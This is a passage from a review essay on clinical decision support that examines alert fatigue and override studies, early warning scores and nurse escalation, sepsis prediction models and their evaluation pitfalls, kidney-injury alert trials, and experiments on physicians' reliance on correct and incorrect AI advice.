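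*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested overload against a related explanation, desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

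Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, but clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. For example, a clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, the rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five to about 10%, or 0.49. On these figures, adding reminders would reduce the total number accepted.

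Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Ancker and colleagues count this as overload, because clinicians have to dismiss the repeats. But the drop is equally consistent with clinicians learning that repeats seldom contain anything new. Overriding reminders may also cause the repeats. If accepted reminders disappear and overridden ones come back, clinicians who override more will see more repeats.

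To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, the reminder for flu vaccination, which many patients have already had by late in the season. Six reminders are few, however, and the paper cites a trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

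Unlike clinic records, an experiment can separate the effect of the number of alerts from that of their usefulness. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had 127 university students enter 60 drug orders in a hospital prescribing program. Alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of orders, and either few or many of the alerts were relevant. The students then entered 20 more orders, which had the same ten alerts for everyone.

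Students who had seen few alerts spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each of these alerts, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the groups that had seen more. The relevance of the earlier alerts made no difference. These results suggest that overload matters more than relevance, but the students had little chance to learn how useful the alerts were because nobody told them whether their responses were right. Baysari and colleagues note that doctors rarely get such feedback either. Students who read for less time responded correctly about as often as the others, so shorter reading did no clear harm.

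#### Dismissal as a habit

A third possibility, proposed in *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017), is that doctors who see too many alerts come to override them automatically, without reading them. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) looked for this in 66,049 alerts at a Singapore hospital. The alert prompted doctors to check whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, which can cause infection. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it. It appeared an average of about 35 times per patient. Doctors dismissed 91% of the alerts, and dismissed 72.5% of all alerts within three seconds.

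Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a habit strength *H*, which starts at 0 and changes after every alert:

new *H* = *H* + α(*a* − *H*),

where *a* is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 if she acts on it, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, one dismissal raises *H* to 0.10 and ten in a row raise it to 0.65. Acting on the next alert lowers it only to 0.59. Doctors with a higher *H* were more likely to dismiss the next alert, even after the analysis allowed for stable differences between doctors.

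The average time per alert also fell, from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first alert to 2.4 at the sixtieth. Doctors don't need to reread a text they have already seen many times, so the drop doesn't prove that they had stopped thinking. Doctors who knew that their patients still needed the catheter would also dismiss the alert every time, but they could have stopped it by giving the reason once, and few did.

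*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in an emergency department overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, so habit alone can't explain the overrides.

### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a serious condition, and software detects it with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. (The figures are invented.)

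| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has the condition | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Does not have it | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 110 alerts (11%) are correct, so a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right 89% of the time. But the alerts are still informative, because a patient with one is more than five times as likely to have the condition as the average patient, whose risk is 2%.

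Whether she should check depends on what a check costs and what finding a case is worth. Checking pays if

positive predictive value × value of finding a case > cost of one check.

If a clinician has to check about nine alerts to find one case, and each check takes two minutes, she spends about 18 minutes per case. When the condition can kill within days and has a good treatment, finding a case is worth the 18 minutes, and dismissing the alerts unread is a failure to act. When treatment could wait until the next visit, ignoring them may be sensible.

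The checking time per new case rises if the alerts repeat what the doctor already knows. Suppose she has already diagnosed nine of the 12 patients. Then she learns something new from only three of the 110 alerts, and each new case takes 73 minutes of checking. The software's positive predictive value is still 11%, so a designer and a doctor can disagree about whether the same alert is useful.

For drug alerts as a whole, checking can take a great deal of time for each harm it prevents. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014, about 5.5 million of them wrongly, and that about 196,600 patients were harmed as a result. That is one harmed patient for about every 290 dismissals. At half a minute per alert, doctors would have spent almost two and a half hours to prevent each case of harm, even if careful reading had prevented them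 all. Hospitals would therefore do better to find out which dismissed alerts lead to harm than to tell doctors to read every alert.

A doctor can also make a reasonable decision that turns out badly. If she dismisses an alert after checking the record and finding nothing to support it, she has not failed to act, even if the patient proves to be one of the 12. Closing the window in half a second turns out well only by luck, when the patient happens to be one of the 98.

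### Fatigue, aversion and inertia

Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice because it came from a machine, when the same advice would have been accepted from a person. Suppose three doctors override a correct alert about a patient's high blood pressure. The first has already closed 30 alerts that day and closes this one without reading it, which is alert fatigue. The second reads it but rejects it because it came from a computer, although she would have listened to a pharmacist, which is algorithm aversion. The third agrees that the high blood pressure needs treatment but moves on to the patient's sore knee, which is clinical inertia and would have happened without the software.

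The record shows the same override for all three doctors, but they need different remedies. Removing useless alerts might help the first doctor but would not help the last. Override studies cannot detect algorithm aversion, because they don't compare a computer's warning with the same warning from a colleague. Research in other fields is mixed, and people sometimes prefer a computer's advice to a person's.

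The pattern of overrides also suggests that aversion to advice from machines is not the main cause, since doctors who disliked such advice should reject it fairly evenly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. They seem to have read the alerts and treated past use as a sign of safety. The override rate also stayed between 34% and 40% each year from 2020 to 2024, so this narrowly aimed alert caused no visible fatigue.

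### Why clinicians trust silence and dismiss alarms

Clinicians seem to trust software too much in some studies and too little in others, partly because the studies tested different people. The students in Lyell's study were novices who expected accurate alerts, whereas doctors on a ward have seen thousands of alerts. But the same person can also trust the same program too much at some times and too little at others.

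*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats acting on an alarm and accepting the absence of one as separate behaviours. In the worked example, the software is right 11% of the time when it raises an alert and 99% of the time when it doesn't (882 of 890 patients). A doctor who learned from experience would therefore come to ignore alerts and trust the absence of one. Both habits would usually be right, but together they would lead her to miss all 20 patients who warranted an alert, 12 because she dismissed it and eight because the software never raised one.

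Research outside medicine supports the idea that a system's past accuracy affects how people respond to it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how operators who meet many false alarms lose trust and respond more slowly or less often. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people are more likely to stop monitoring a highly reliable system. But in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable. Past accuracy can influence only users who find out about it, and a doctor who overrides an alert seldom hears what happened to the patient.

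The form of an alert affects how often doctors act on it. According to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts at a Chinese specialty hospital stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and simple reminders 1%. Trust explains only part of this difference, because the hospital used stronger alerts for more serious problems and a doctor cannot ignore a mandatory alert as easily as a reminder.

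The effort each response required may explain why students in Lyell's experiment followed false alerts while those in Baysari's were reluctant to follow correct ones. Lyell's students could satisfy an alert by removing the drug, but had to give a reason to keep it. Baysari's students had to prescribe a list of drugs as quickly as possible, and overriding an alert let them complete the list. Their odds of responding correctly were 4.5 times as high when they had to override an irrelevant alert as when they had to cancel a wrong order. In both experiments, many of the errors involved choosing the response that took less work. Checking whether an alert is correct takes more effort than following or overriding it, because the doctor has to leave the order and open another page.

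The type of alert, its past accuracy and the time and effort needed to check it can therefore explain much of the contradiction. No study here varied all three for the same clinicians, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Removing and redesigning alerts

A lower override rate after a hospital removes alerts is weak evidence that clinicians have become more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. Suppose pharmacists accepted seven of 100 alerts, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode. They would still accept the same seven, now out of 50, and the override rate would fall to 86% with no change in their behaviour. The pharmacists would still benefit from having 50 fewer interruptions.

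*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a larger removal of alerts, at a hospital where 55% of the doctors surveyed admitted to dismissing them unread. The hospital then withdrew two kinds of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. The withdrawn alerts had probably done little, but if one in 10,000 had prevented a serious error, removing them would cause about one more such error a month, too few to notice in overall prescribing figures.

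The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched at different times to software that warned only of high-risk drug combinations. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, patients received 12% to 14% fewer of these combinations after the switch. Staff also monitored more of the remaining ones properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care. These results are based on the drugs patients received rather than how doctors responded to alerts, so they cannot be an artefact of counting fewer alerts. However, only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit may come from introducing alerts rather than reducing them.

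Carefully selected alerts can also get a good response from the start. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes anticoagulant alerts that were tested with users and included only warnings on which experts clearly agreed. In a pilot, doctors changed the order after 83 of 243 alerts (34%).

Far less is known about whether alerts prevent harm. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one other study, with 43,413 patients in all. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed their prescribing. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the plausible range ran from 44% lower to 34% higher.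 These studies therefore don't establish how much harm clinicians do by dismissing correct warnings. Some interactions clearly matter, such as the one between warfarin and the antibiotic in Strom's hard-stop trial. Averaging over every alert in a program can hide the benefit of warning about those few.

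## Warning scores and the decision to call for help

Unlike the drug alerts that doctors mostly dismiss, a warning score is meant to prompt escalation, a call to a more senior clinician or a specialist team when a patient is getting worse. The person reading the score is usually a nurse, who often can't order the treatment and has to persuade someone else to come.

### From six measurements to a phone call

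British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which dates from 2012 and which the Royal College of Physicians revised in 2017. The nurse takes six measurements and notes whether the patient is receiving oxygen. Each item adds up to three points, with more points for readings further from normal, and the total can reach 20. Suppose the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia has these readings at ten in the evening (the readings are invented):

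| Item | Her reading | Range that adds nothing | Points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 12–20 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Receiving oxygen | No | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 111–219 | 0 |
| Pulse | 108 | 51–90 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.9 °C | 36.1–38.0 °C | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 |

Under the national protocol, the nurse should get an urgent review if the total score is 5 or 6, or if any single reading scores 3. At a total of 7 or more, the nurse should call an emergency team. If the total is 4 and no single reading scores 3, the nurse has to decide whether to call someone or just measure more often.

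If the woman's pulse were 111 instead of 108, it would score two points and her total would be 5. Three extra beats a minute hardly change her risk, but they change what the protocol requires the nurse to do. Some cut-off is unavoidable, because a doctor either comes or doesn't. But a cut-off treats a total of 4 the same whether the patient scored 0 that afternoon or has scored 4 all week.

The cut-offs for blood pressure are the same for every adult. If the woman's usual systolic pressure is still around 150, a reading of 118 is a large drop, but it adds nothing to her score. Treatment also affects the total. If the nurse gave her oxygen and her saturation rose to 97%, she would lose one point for saturation and gain two for receiving oxygen, bringing her total to 5.

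The total also depends on someone counting the patient's breaths. For *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use*, Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 nurses at a London hospital. Some complained that colleagues made up the breathing rate. One described a patient who was visibly catching his breath while his chart showed a rate of 20. If someone had written 20 for the woman with pneumonia, her total would have been 2.

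Even accurately measured vital signs can't reveal every patient in danger. Smith, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Automaticity and Habit in Recognition and Responses to Clinical Deterioration*, cite research in which about 60% of deteriorating patients had abnormal vital signs before a serious event such as a cardiac arrest. A score based on vital signs would have been unlikely to identify the other 40%.

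### A reason to wake the doctor

A junior nurse who thinks a patient looks worse may have only an impression to report, which a busy doctor can easily dismiss. The main argument for warning scores is that they give the nurse firmer evidence. *Beyond statistical prediction* (2013) describes interviews with 27 nurses and 30 doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Most had recently cared for a child whose deterioration the score had missed or for whom it had raised a false alarm.

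Nurses there calculated the score by hand, usually every four hours, and a score of 9 prompted a call to an emergency team. Several nurses said that a high score helped when a doctor disagreed with them. One said it showed that "It is not just you freaking out." A senior doctor said that a bad feeling together with a score of 9 was more persuasive than a bad feeling alone. Nurses who were new to children's care also used the scoring sheet to look up the normal pulse for a child's age.

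Scores for children can be useful in this way even when they predict poorly. *Beyond statistical prediction* lists an earlier evaluation in which a score of 7 or more identified 64% of the children who went on to need urgent intensive care or resuscitation, but only 9% of the children it flagged went on to need either. A nurse who calls for help with a flagged child usually has other reasons for concern, such as the child's colour or breathing. If she calls only when the score and her own impression agree, more than 9% of her calls should be justified.

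The people in the study had seen the score fail, so their support for it is more convincing than praise from people who had not. But they were describing their own experience, and the interviews don't show that children got help sooner. The hospital introduced the emergency team together with the score, and anyone could call that team about any concern, so the team may account for some of the benefit they described. Doctors and nurses reported that the score barely changed when a child had a sudden seizure or became confused. It was always high for children whose readings were always abnormal, so staff learned little from it.

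### Waiting for the number

A high warning score gives a nurse authority when she calls for help, but a low one can undermine her. One nurse interviewed by Nadaf and colleagues said she had often looked at a patient who was clearly "not okay" while the score was about zero, and the doctor had pointed to the zero. In such a case the nurse has noticed the problem and tried to act on it, but the score falsely reassures the doctor, who hasn't seen the patient.

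Nadaf and colleagues also report that junior nurses trust the score over their own unease. A senior nurse described scores that rose from 0 to 2 and then to 3 without anyone calling for help, because the hospital's policy required a call at 5. This could be automation bias if the nurses at the bedside were not worried, since they may have relied on the score instead of their own assessment. It is closer to clinical inertia if they were worried and still waited, because they had recognised the problem and failed to act. The national protocol leaves the decision about lower scores to the nurse, so it does not require waiting.

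The evidence that junior nurses wait for a high score before calling for help comes largely from what senior nurses said about them. The junior nurses mostly described following the protocol, and one feared getting into trouble if she didn't. That fear would push her to call at a high score, but it wouldn't necessarily stop her from calling at a low one. "Junior" referred to pay grade, not years of nursing. Half of the 16 nurses had trained overseas, and one nurse on the junior grade had 12 years' experience but only nine months in Britain.

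Other delays at the hospital had little to do with trust in the score. Healthcare assistants, who are not registered nurses, took most of the measurements. They might spend an hour going round ten patients before telling the nurse about any of them. Some senior nurses told the hospital's critical care outreach team not to come after a high score because they felt they were already giving the right treatment. They may often have been right, but the patient went without a second opinion.

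The outreach team could see scores remotely and phoned the ward when one was high. Junior nurses found this reassuring. However, the call depends on the same score the nurse already sees, so it does not protect a patient who is getting worse but has a score of only 3.

#### Habit

Nurses may also respond to a score out of habit. Smith and colleagues surveyed 220 nursing staff at four hospitals in the UK, Singapore and Finland that use the revised score. The survey listed 22 actions, such as measuring the breathing rate or phoning the outreach team. For each action they performed, staff rated how far they did it automatically or without thinking. The average ratings ranged from 3.5 to 4.0 on a scale of 1 to 5.

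Habit can save time when a score is high, because a nurse who phones for help automatically doesn't stop to wonder whether she is bothering someone. The danger is that she may move on to the next patient just as automatically when the score is low. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility, but their survey can't confirm it, because it asked what staff did and didn't measure delays or calls that nobody made. A nurse may also record a pulse out of habit and still think carefully about what it means.

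Staff with more years in their job did not report stronger habits. This doesn't settle whether junior nurses rely on the score more than senior ones, because years in a job are a crude measure of how often someone has dealt with a deteriorating patient. Only 63% of the staff surveyed said they asked the family how the patient seemed, and those who did were among the least likely to do it by habit. The score has no entry for the family's opinion, although relatives may notice a change before it shows in the vital signs.

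Smith and colleagues suggest that nurses decide in advance on a rule for cases the score misses. For example, if the score is low but the patient says she feels worse, the nurse will examine her more thoroughly. Habit would then prompt the check, but the rule still needs testing on wards.

#### What interviews can establish

Interviews are useful for showing how a failure can happen. Hospital records might show that a patient scored 3 for six hours, with no record of a call, but not that the nurse was worried, or that she did call and the doctor answered by quoting the score. Without accounts like those in the London study, researchers would not know to look for either possibility.

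Sixteen interviews at one hospital can't show how often nurses wait for a score of 5 before calling for help. The people who volunteered may have had more to complain about than their colleagues, and Nadaf and colleagues did not compare their accounts with patients' records. The interviews also don't show that nurses would call sooner without a score, and those who wait for a 5 may still call earlier than they would have without one. Nadaf and colleagues accept that clinical judgement alone was not enough before the score was introduced. They cite a 2012 study, which estimated that 5.2% of deaths in English hospitals were probably preventable and attributed 31% of those to poor monitoring.

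In a better test, nurses would record when they first became worried about a patient, and researchers would measure how long it took for someone to call for help. If wards were randomly assigned to show or hide the total score, researchers could see whether showing it shortens that time for some patients and lengthens it for others.

### Sepsis models that learn from doctors' orders

The woman's pneumonia could lead to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed. Hospitals have therefore turned to statistical models that use much more of the patient's record than six measurements. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released one in 2018 that gives each patient a score from 0 to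 100. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics.

This input can make the model look better than it is, a problem researchers call label leakage. Suppose the woman's doctor suspects sepsis at two in the morning and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model takes in the new data, and at 2:20 her score crosses the alert threshold. At three o'clock her results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares those two times will credit the model with a warning 40 minutes in advance, although the doctor had already started treatment.

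In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from such late scores. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected) before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then evaluated the model three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

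| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's scores therefore did not distinguish the two groups before doctors began to act.

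Label leakage does not explain the whole drop. Early in a stay the record contains less data, so sepsis is harder for any model to predict. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from information such as vital signs, nursing scores and age, without using any orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, suggests that more than half of the Epic model's drop may come from the difficulty of the task. A lactate order also doesn't prove that the doctor had recognised sepsis, so some alerts after such an order may still have been useful.

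An external validation of the same version in 2021 had already found that it performed poorly. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, close to Kamran's figure for scores from before patients met the criteria. Judging by Kamran's evidence, even that result overstated the model's performance, because it included scores from after doctors had begun to act.

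#### The newer version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals adjust to their own patients, and these findings don't apply to it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested that version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers also excluded scores from after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. When the model caught a case, it typically gave its warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the health system. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

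Most of the newer model's alerts are still false. With the threshold low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply copy another hospital's threshold. EHRIntelligence reports a study of Epic's sepsis scores in which raising the threshold reduced false alarms but led to more missed cases and made late detection worse.

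The model's measured accuracy also depends on how the scores are counted. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of evaluating the newer version in 31,951 hospital stays. Using each patient's highest score before sepsis gave an area under the curve of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. Counting every score separately lowered these to 0.62 and 4%. The higher figures suit a manager who wants to know whether the software will flag most sepsis patients at some point, but a nurse deciding what a patient's current score means needs the lower ones.

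A model can also give a correct warning too late because it predicts the wrong event. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard criteria. A model that perfectly predicted four hours ahead when a patient would meet those criteria would have warned them three hours after they would have started treatment. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case than on a ward with 20 other patients, so the real gap could be smaller.

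### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

Accuracy figures don't measure patient benefit, which depends on what clinicians do after the alert. Results for Epic's model conflict even on whether treatment starts sooner. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics sooner, but ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes one in which they got them sooner and left hospital earlier.

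The best-known evidence of benefit comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. About 2,000 clinicians at five sites used it in more than 760,000 patient encounters, according to Scientific American. In the main analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

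All of those patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with slow or missing ones, not hospitals that have TREWS with hospitals that don't. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, rates the study at serious risk of bias because clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are more obviously ill. Good staffing would make prompt responses look more beneficial than they are, while treating the sickest patients first would make them look less beneficial than they are. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but staffing and a patient's appearance are hard to find in a record.

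COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model from the University of California San Diego, sent alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a before-and-after study of 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments. According to HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes*, the death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of sepsis tests and treatments rose by 5.0 percentage points.

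The increase in recommended care is unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. For every 100 patients, five more received the full set of treatments and 1.9 fewer died, so the full set would have had to save about two in five of those extra patients. That is far more than would be expected from a somewhat more complete set of treatments. Some patients may have benefited from starting the same treatment earlier, which the 5.0-point increase would not capture. Something else in the departments may also have improved. The researchers adjusted for the mix of patients, the season and the existing trend, but they had no comparison group without the alert over the same months.

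#### A preprint on 101,138 encounters

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint from May 2026, reports a larger benefit from Epic's model. It compares 86,884 hospital encounters from before clinicians could see the scores with 14,254 from the four months afterwards. The researchers used the earlier encounters to estimate that 1.82% of the later patients would have died without the model, but 1.21% died. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, at 43.5% instead of 47.0%.

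Reducing antibiotic use would not be worthwhile if some patients then got antibiotics too late. The preprint's abstract reports no evidence "of increased harm from delayed treatment", but it gives a figure only for overtreatment, not for this harm. The lack of evidence is reassuring only if the study could have detected a meaningful increase, which readers can't judge without an estimate and its margin of error.

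The fall in deaths is too large to credit to the model alone. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis made up between 36% and 54% of all deaths in hospital. If the share was similar here, an alert that helped only these patients would have had to prevent roughly 60% to 90% of their deaths to reduce total deaths by a third. The TREWS and COMPOSER studies reported reductions of less than 20% in deaths among patients with sepsis.

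The two periods also seem to have included different patients. Based on the dates and totals, there were about 195 encounters a day before the change and 111 after it. A sepsis alert would not reduce admissions by 43%, so something else must have changed, perhaps which patients were included. Sepsis was also less common in the later period. Early treatment might have prevented some cases, but patients received fewer antibiotics, which makes it more likely that they were less ill to begin with. The statistical model could correct for this only as far as the records captured it.

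The four-month follow-up is short. It runs from late August to late December and misses the rest of the winter, and clinicians may pay more attention to a new alert than to one they have seen for a year. Hospitals that ran the model silently over the same months would have been a much better comparison than an estimate based on the past.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a July 2026 review, found that studies report inconsistently who receives an alert and what score should prompt a call. Hospitals that want to repeat these results may therefore not know what to copy. The US Food and Drug Administration had already cleared a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins in May 2026, according to epocrates. Suchi Saria, who led the research, argues that the software has to warn clinicians before they suspect sepsis, because by then the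 illness may have been developing for hours or days.

### Randomised trials of kidney alerts

Researchers have tested alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in randomised trials. The software alerts clinicians when a patient's blood tests show a sharp rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. A trial by Wilson and colleagues, published in the *BMJ* in 2021, included 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. The software detected the injury in all of them, but clinicians saw a pop-up with a link to a set of suggested orders for only half.

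The alert made no difference overall. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the other group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% without it.

Chance could explain some of that gap, because only 765 of the patients were at those two hospitals and comparing several subgroups will sometimes produce a difference that isn't real. But the trial assigned patients at random within each hospital, so differences between the hospitals can't explain it. An alert could do harm if it led a doctor to stop a drug the patient needed or to give fluid to someone with a weak heart. Wilson and colleagues found that the alert changed some aspects of care, but these changes did not seem to explain the deaths.

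A study that compared only average outcomes before and after the alert's introduction could easily have missed this. The non-teaching hospitals contributed about one patient in eight, so even a large increase in deaths there would have had little effect on the overall average.

Later trials tested alerts that gave clinicians something more specific to do. In 2023 Wilson's group reported on an alert that appeared only for patients taking a drug that might worsen a kidney injury. Doctors stopped such a drug within a day for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% of those without it. Fewer patients in the alert group died, needed dialysis or got worse (23.1% compared with 25.3%), but this difference could be due to chance.

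Aklilu and colleagues went further in a trial of about 4,000 patients, published in *JAMA* in 2024. When the software detected a kidney injury, a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed the patient's record and sent recommendations to the ward. Within a day, clinicians had carried out 33.8% of these, compared with 24.3% of the recommendations that the team wrote for the usual-care group but did not send. Patients did no better, with 19.8% dying, needing dialysis or getting worse, compared with 18.4% under usual care. This may be partly because the team gave its advice remotely and most of it went unused. The advice may also have had little potential to help, since most kinds of acute kidney injury have no specific treatment that a doctor could start earlier.

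## Experiments on clinicians who receive AI advice

Hospital trials can show whether patients did better with an alert, but they seldom show how a doctor responded to a particular piece of wrong advice, because nobody on the ward knew at the time that it was wrong. In experiments with invented or published cases, the researchers already know the right answer, so they can tell when participants follow wrong advice. Lyell's prescribing experiment did this with simple drug alerts. Recent experiments have used image-reading software and large language models, whose advice may come with reasons or references that make it more persuasive.

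### Flawed advice from ChatGPT

Wrong AI advice can mislead physicians even after a 20-hour course in AI literacy. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed such a course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had deliberately inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. Those in the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on a combined measure of diagnostic reasoning.

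The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with any benefit from correct advice. Suppose, for illustration, that physicians would score 70 on their own, 80 with error-free suggestions and 65 with flawed ones. The gap would be 15 points, although flawed suggestions lowered scores by only 5 points from the unaided 70. On the other hand, physicians who never opened ChatGPT could not be misled by it, so the gap probably understates the effect on those who did.

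The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, emphasises that using the model was voluntary. This makes the experiment more like clinical practice, where doctors usually decide whether to ask a chatbot. If they ask mainly when they are unsure, they will also be less able to recognise a wrong answer.

In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Earlier experiments, such as Dratsch's on mammograms, had found similar harm.

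### Benefit and harm in the same 736 decisions

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of AI advice. An experiment with planted errors can't do this, because it doesn't show how much the same software helps when it works normally. The researchers gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians who treat skin disease, from 21 countries. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it relied on. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could keep or change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong advice came from the model itself.

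Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system helped 37 of the physicians, made no difference to eight and left one worse off. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The counts in the paper allow a fuller breakdown:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
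| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%), which is the "false reliance" in the paper's title. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician failed to reach the right answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). Because CORA was right far more often than wrong, these physicians missed more than three times as many correct answers by distrusting good advice as by trusting bad advice. CORA's answer was correct in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who always followed it would have done better than these physicians did.

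This doesn't mean doctors should always follow such a system. Its measured accuracy is inflated because the researchers used only questions for which the system classified the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. Counting right answers also gives missing a melanoma the same weight as choosing the second-best cream for eczema.

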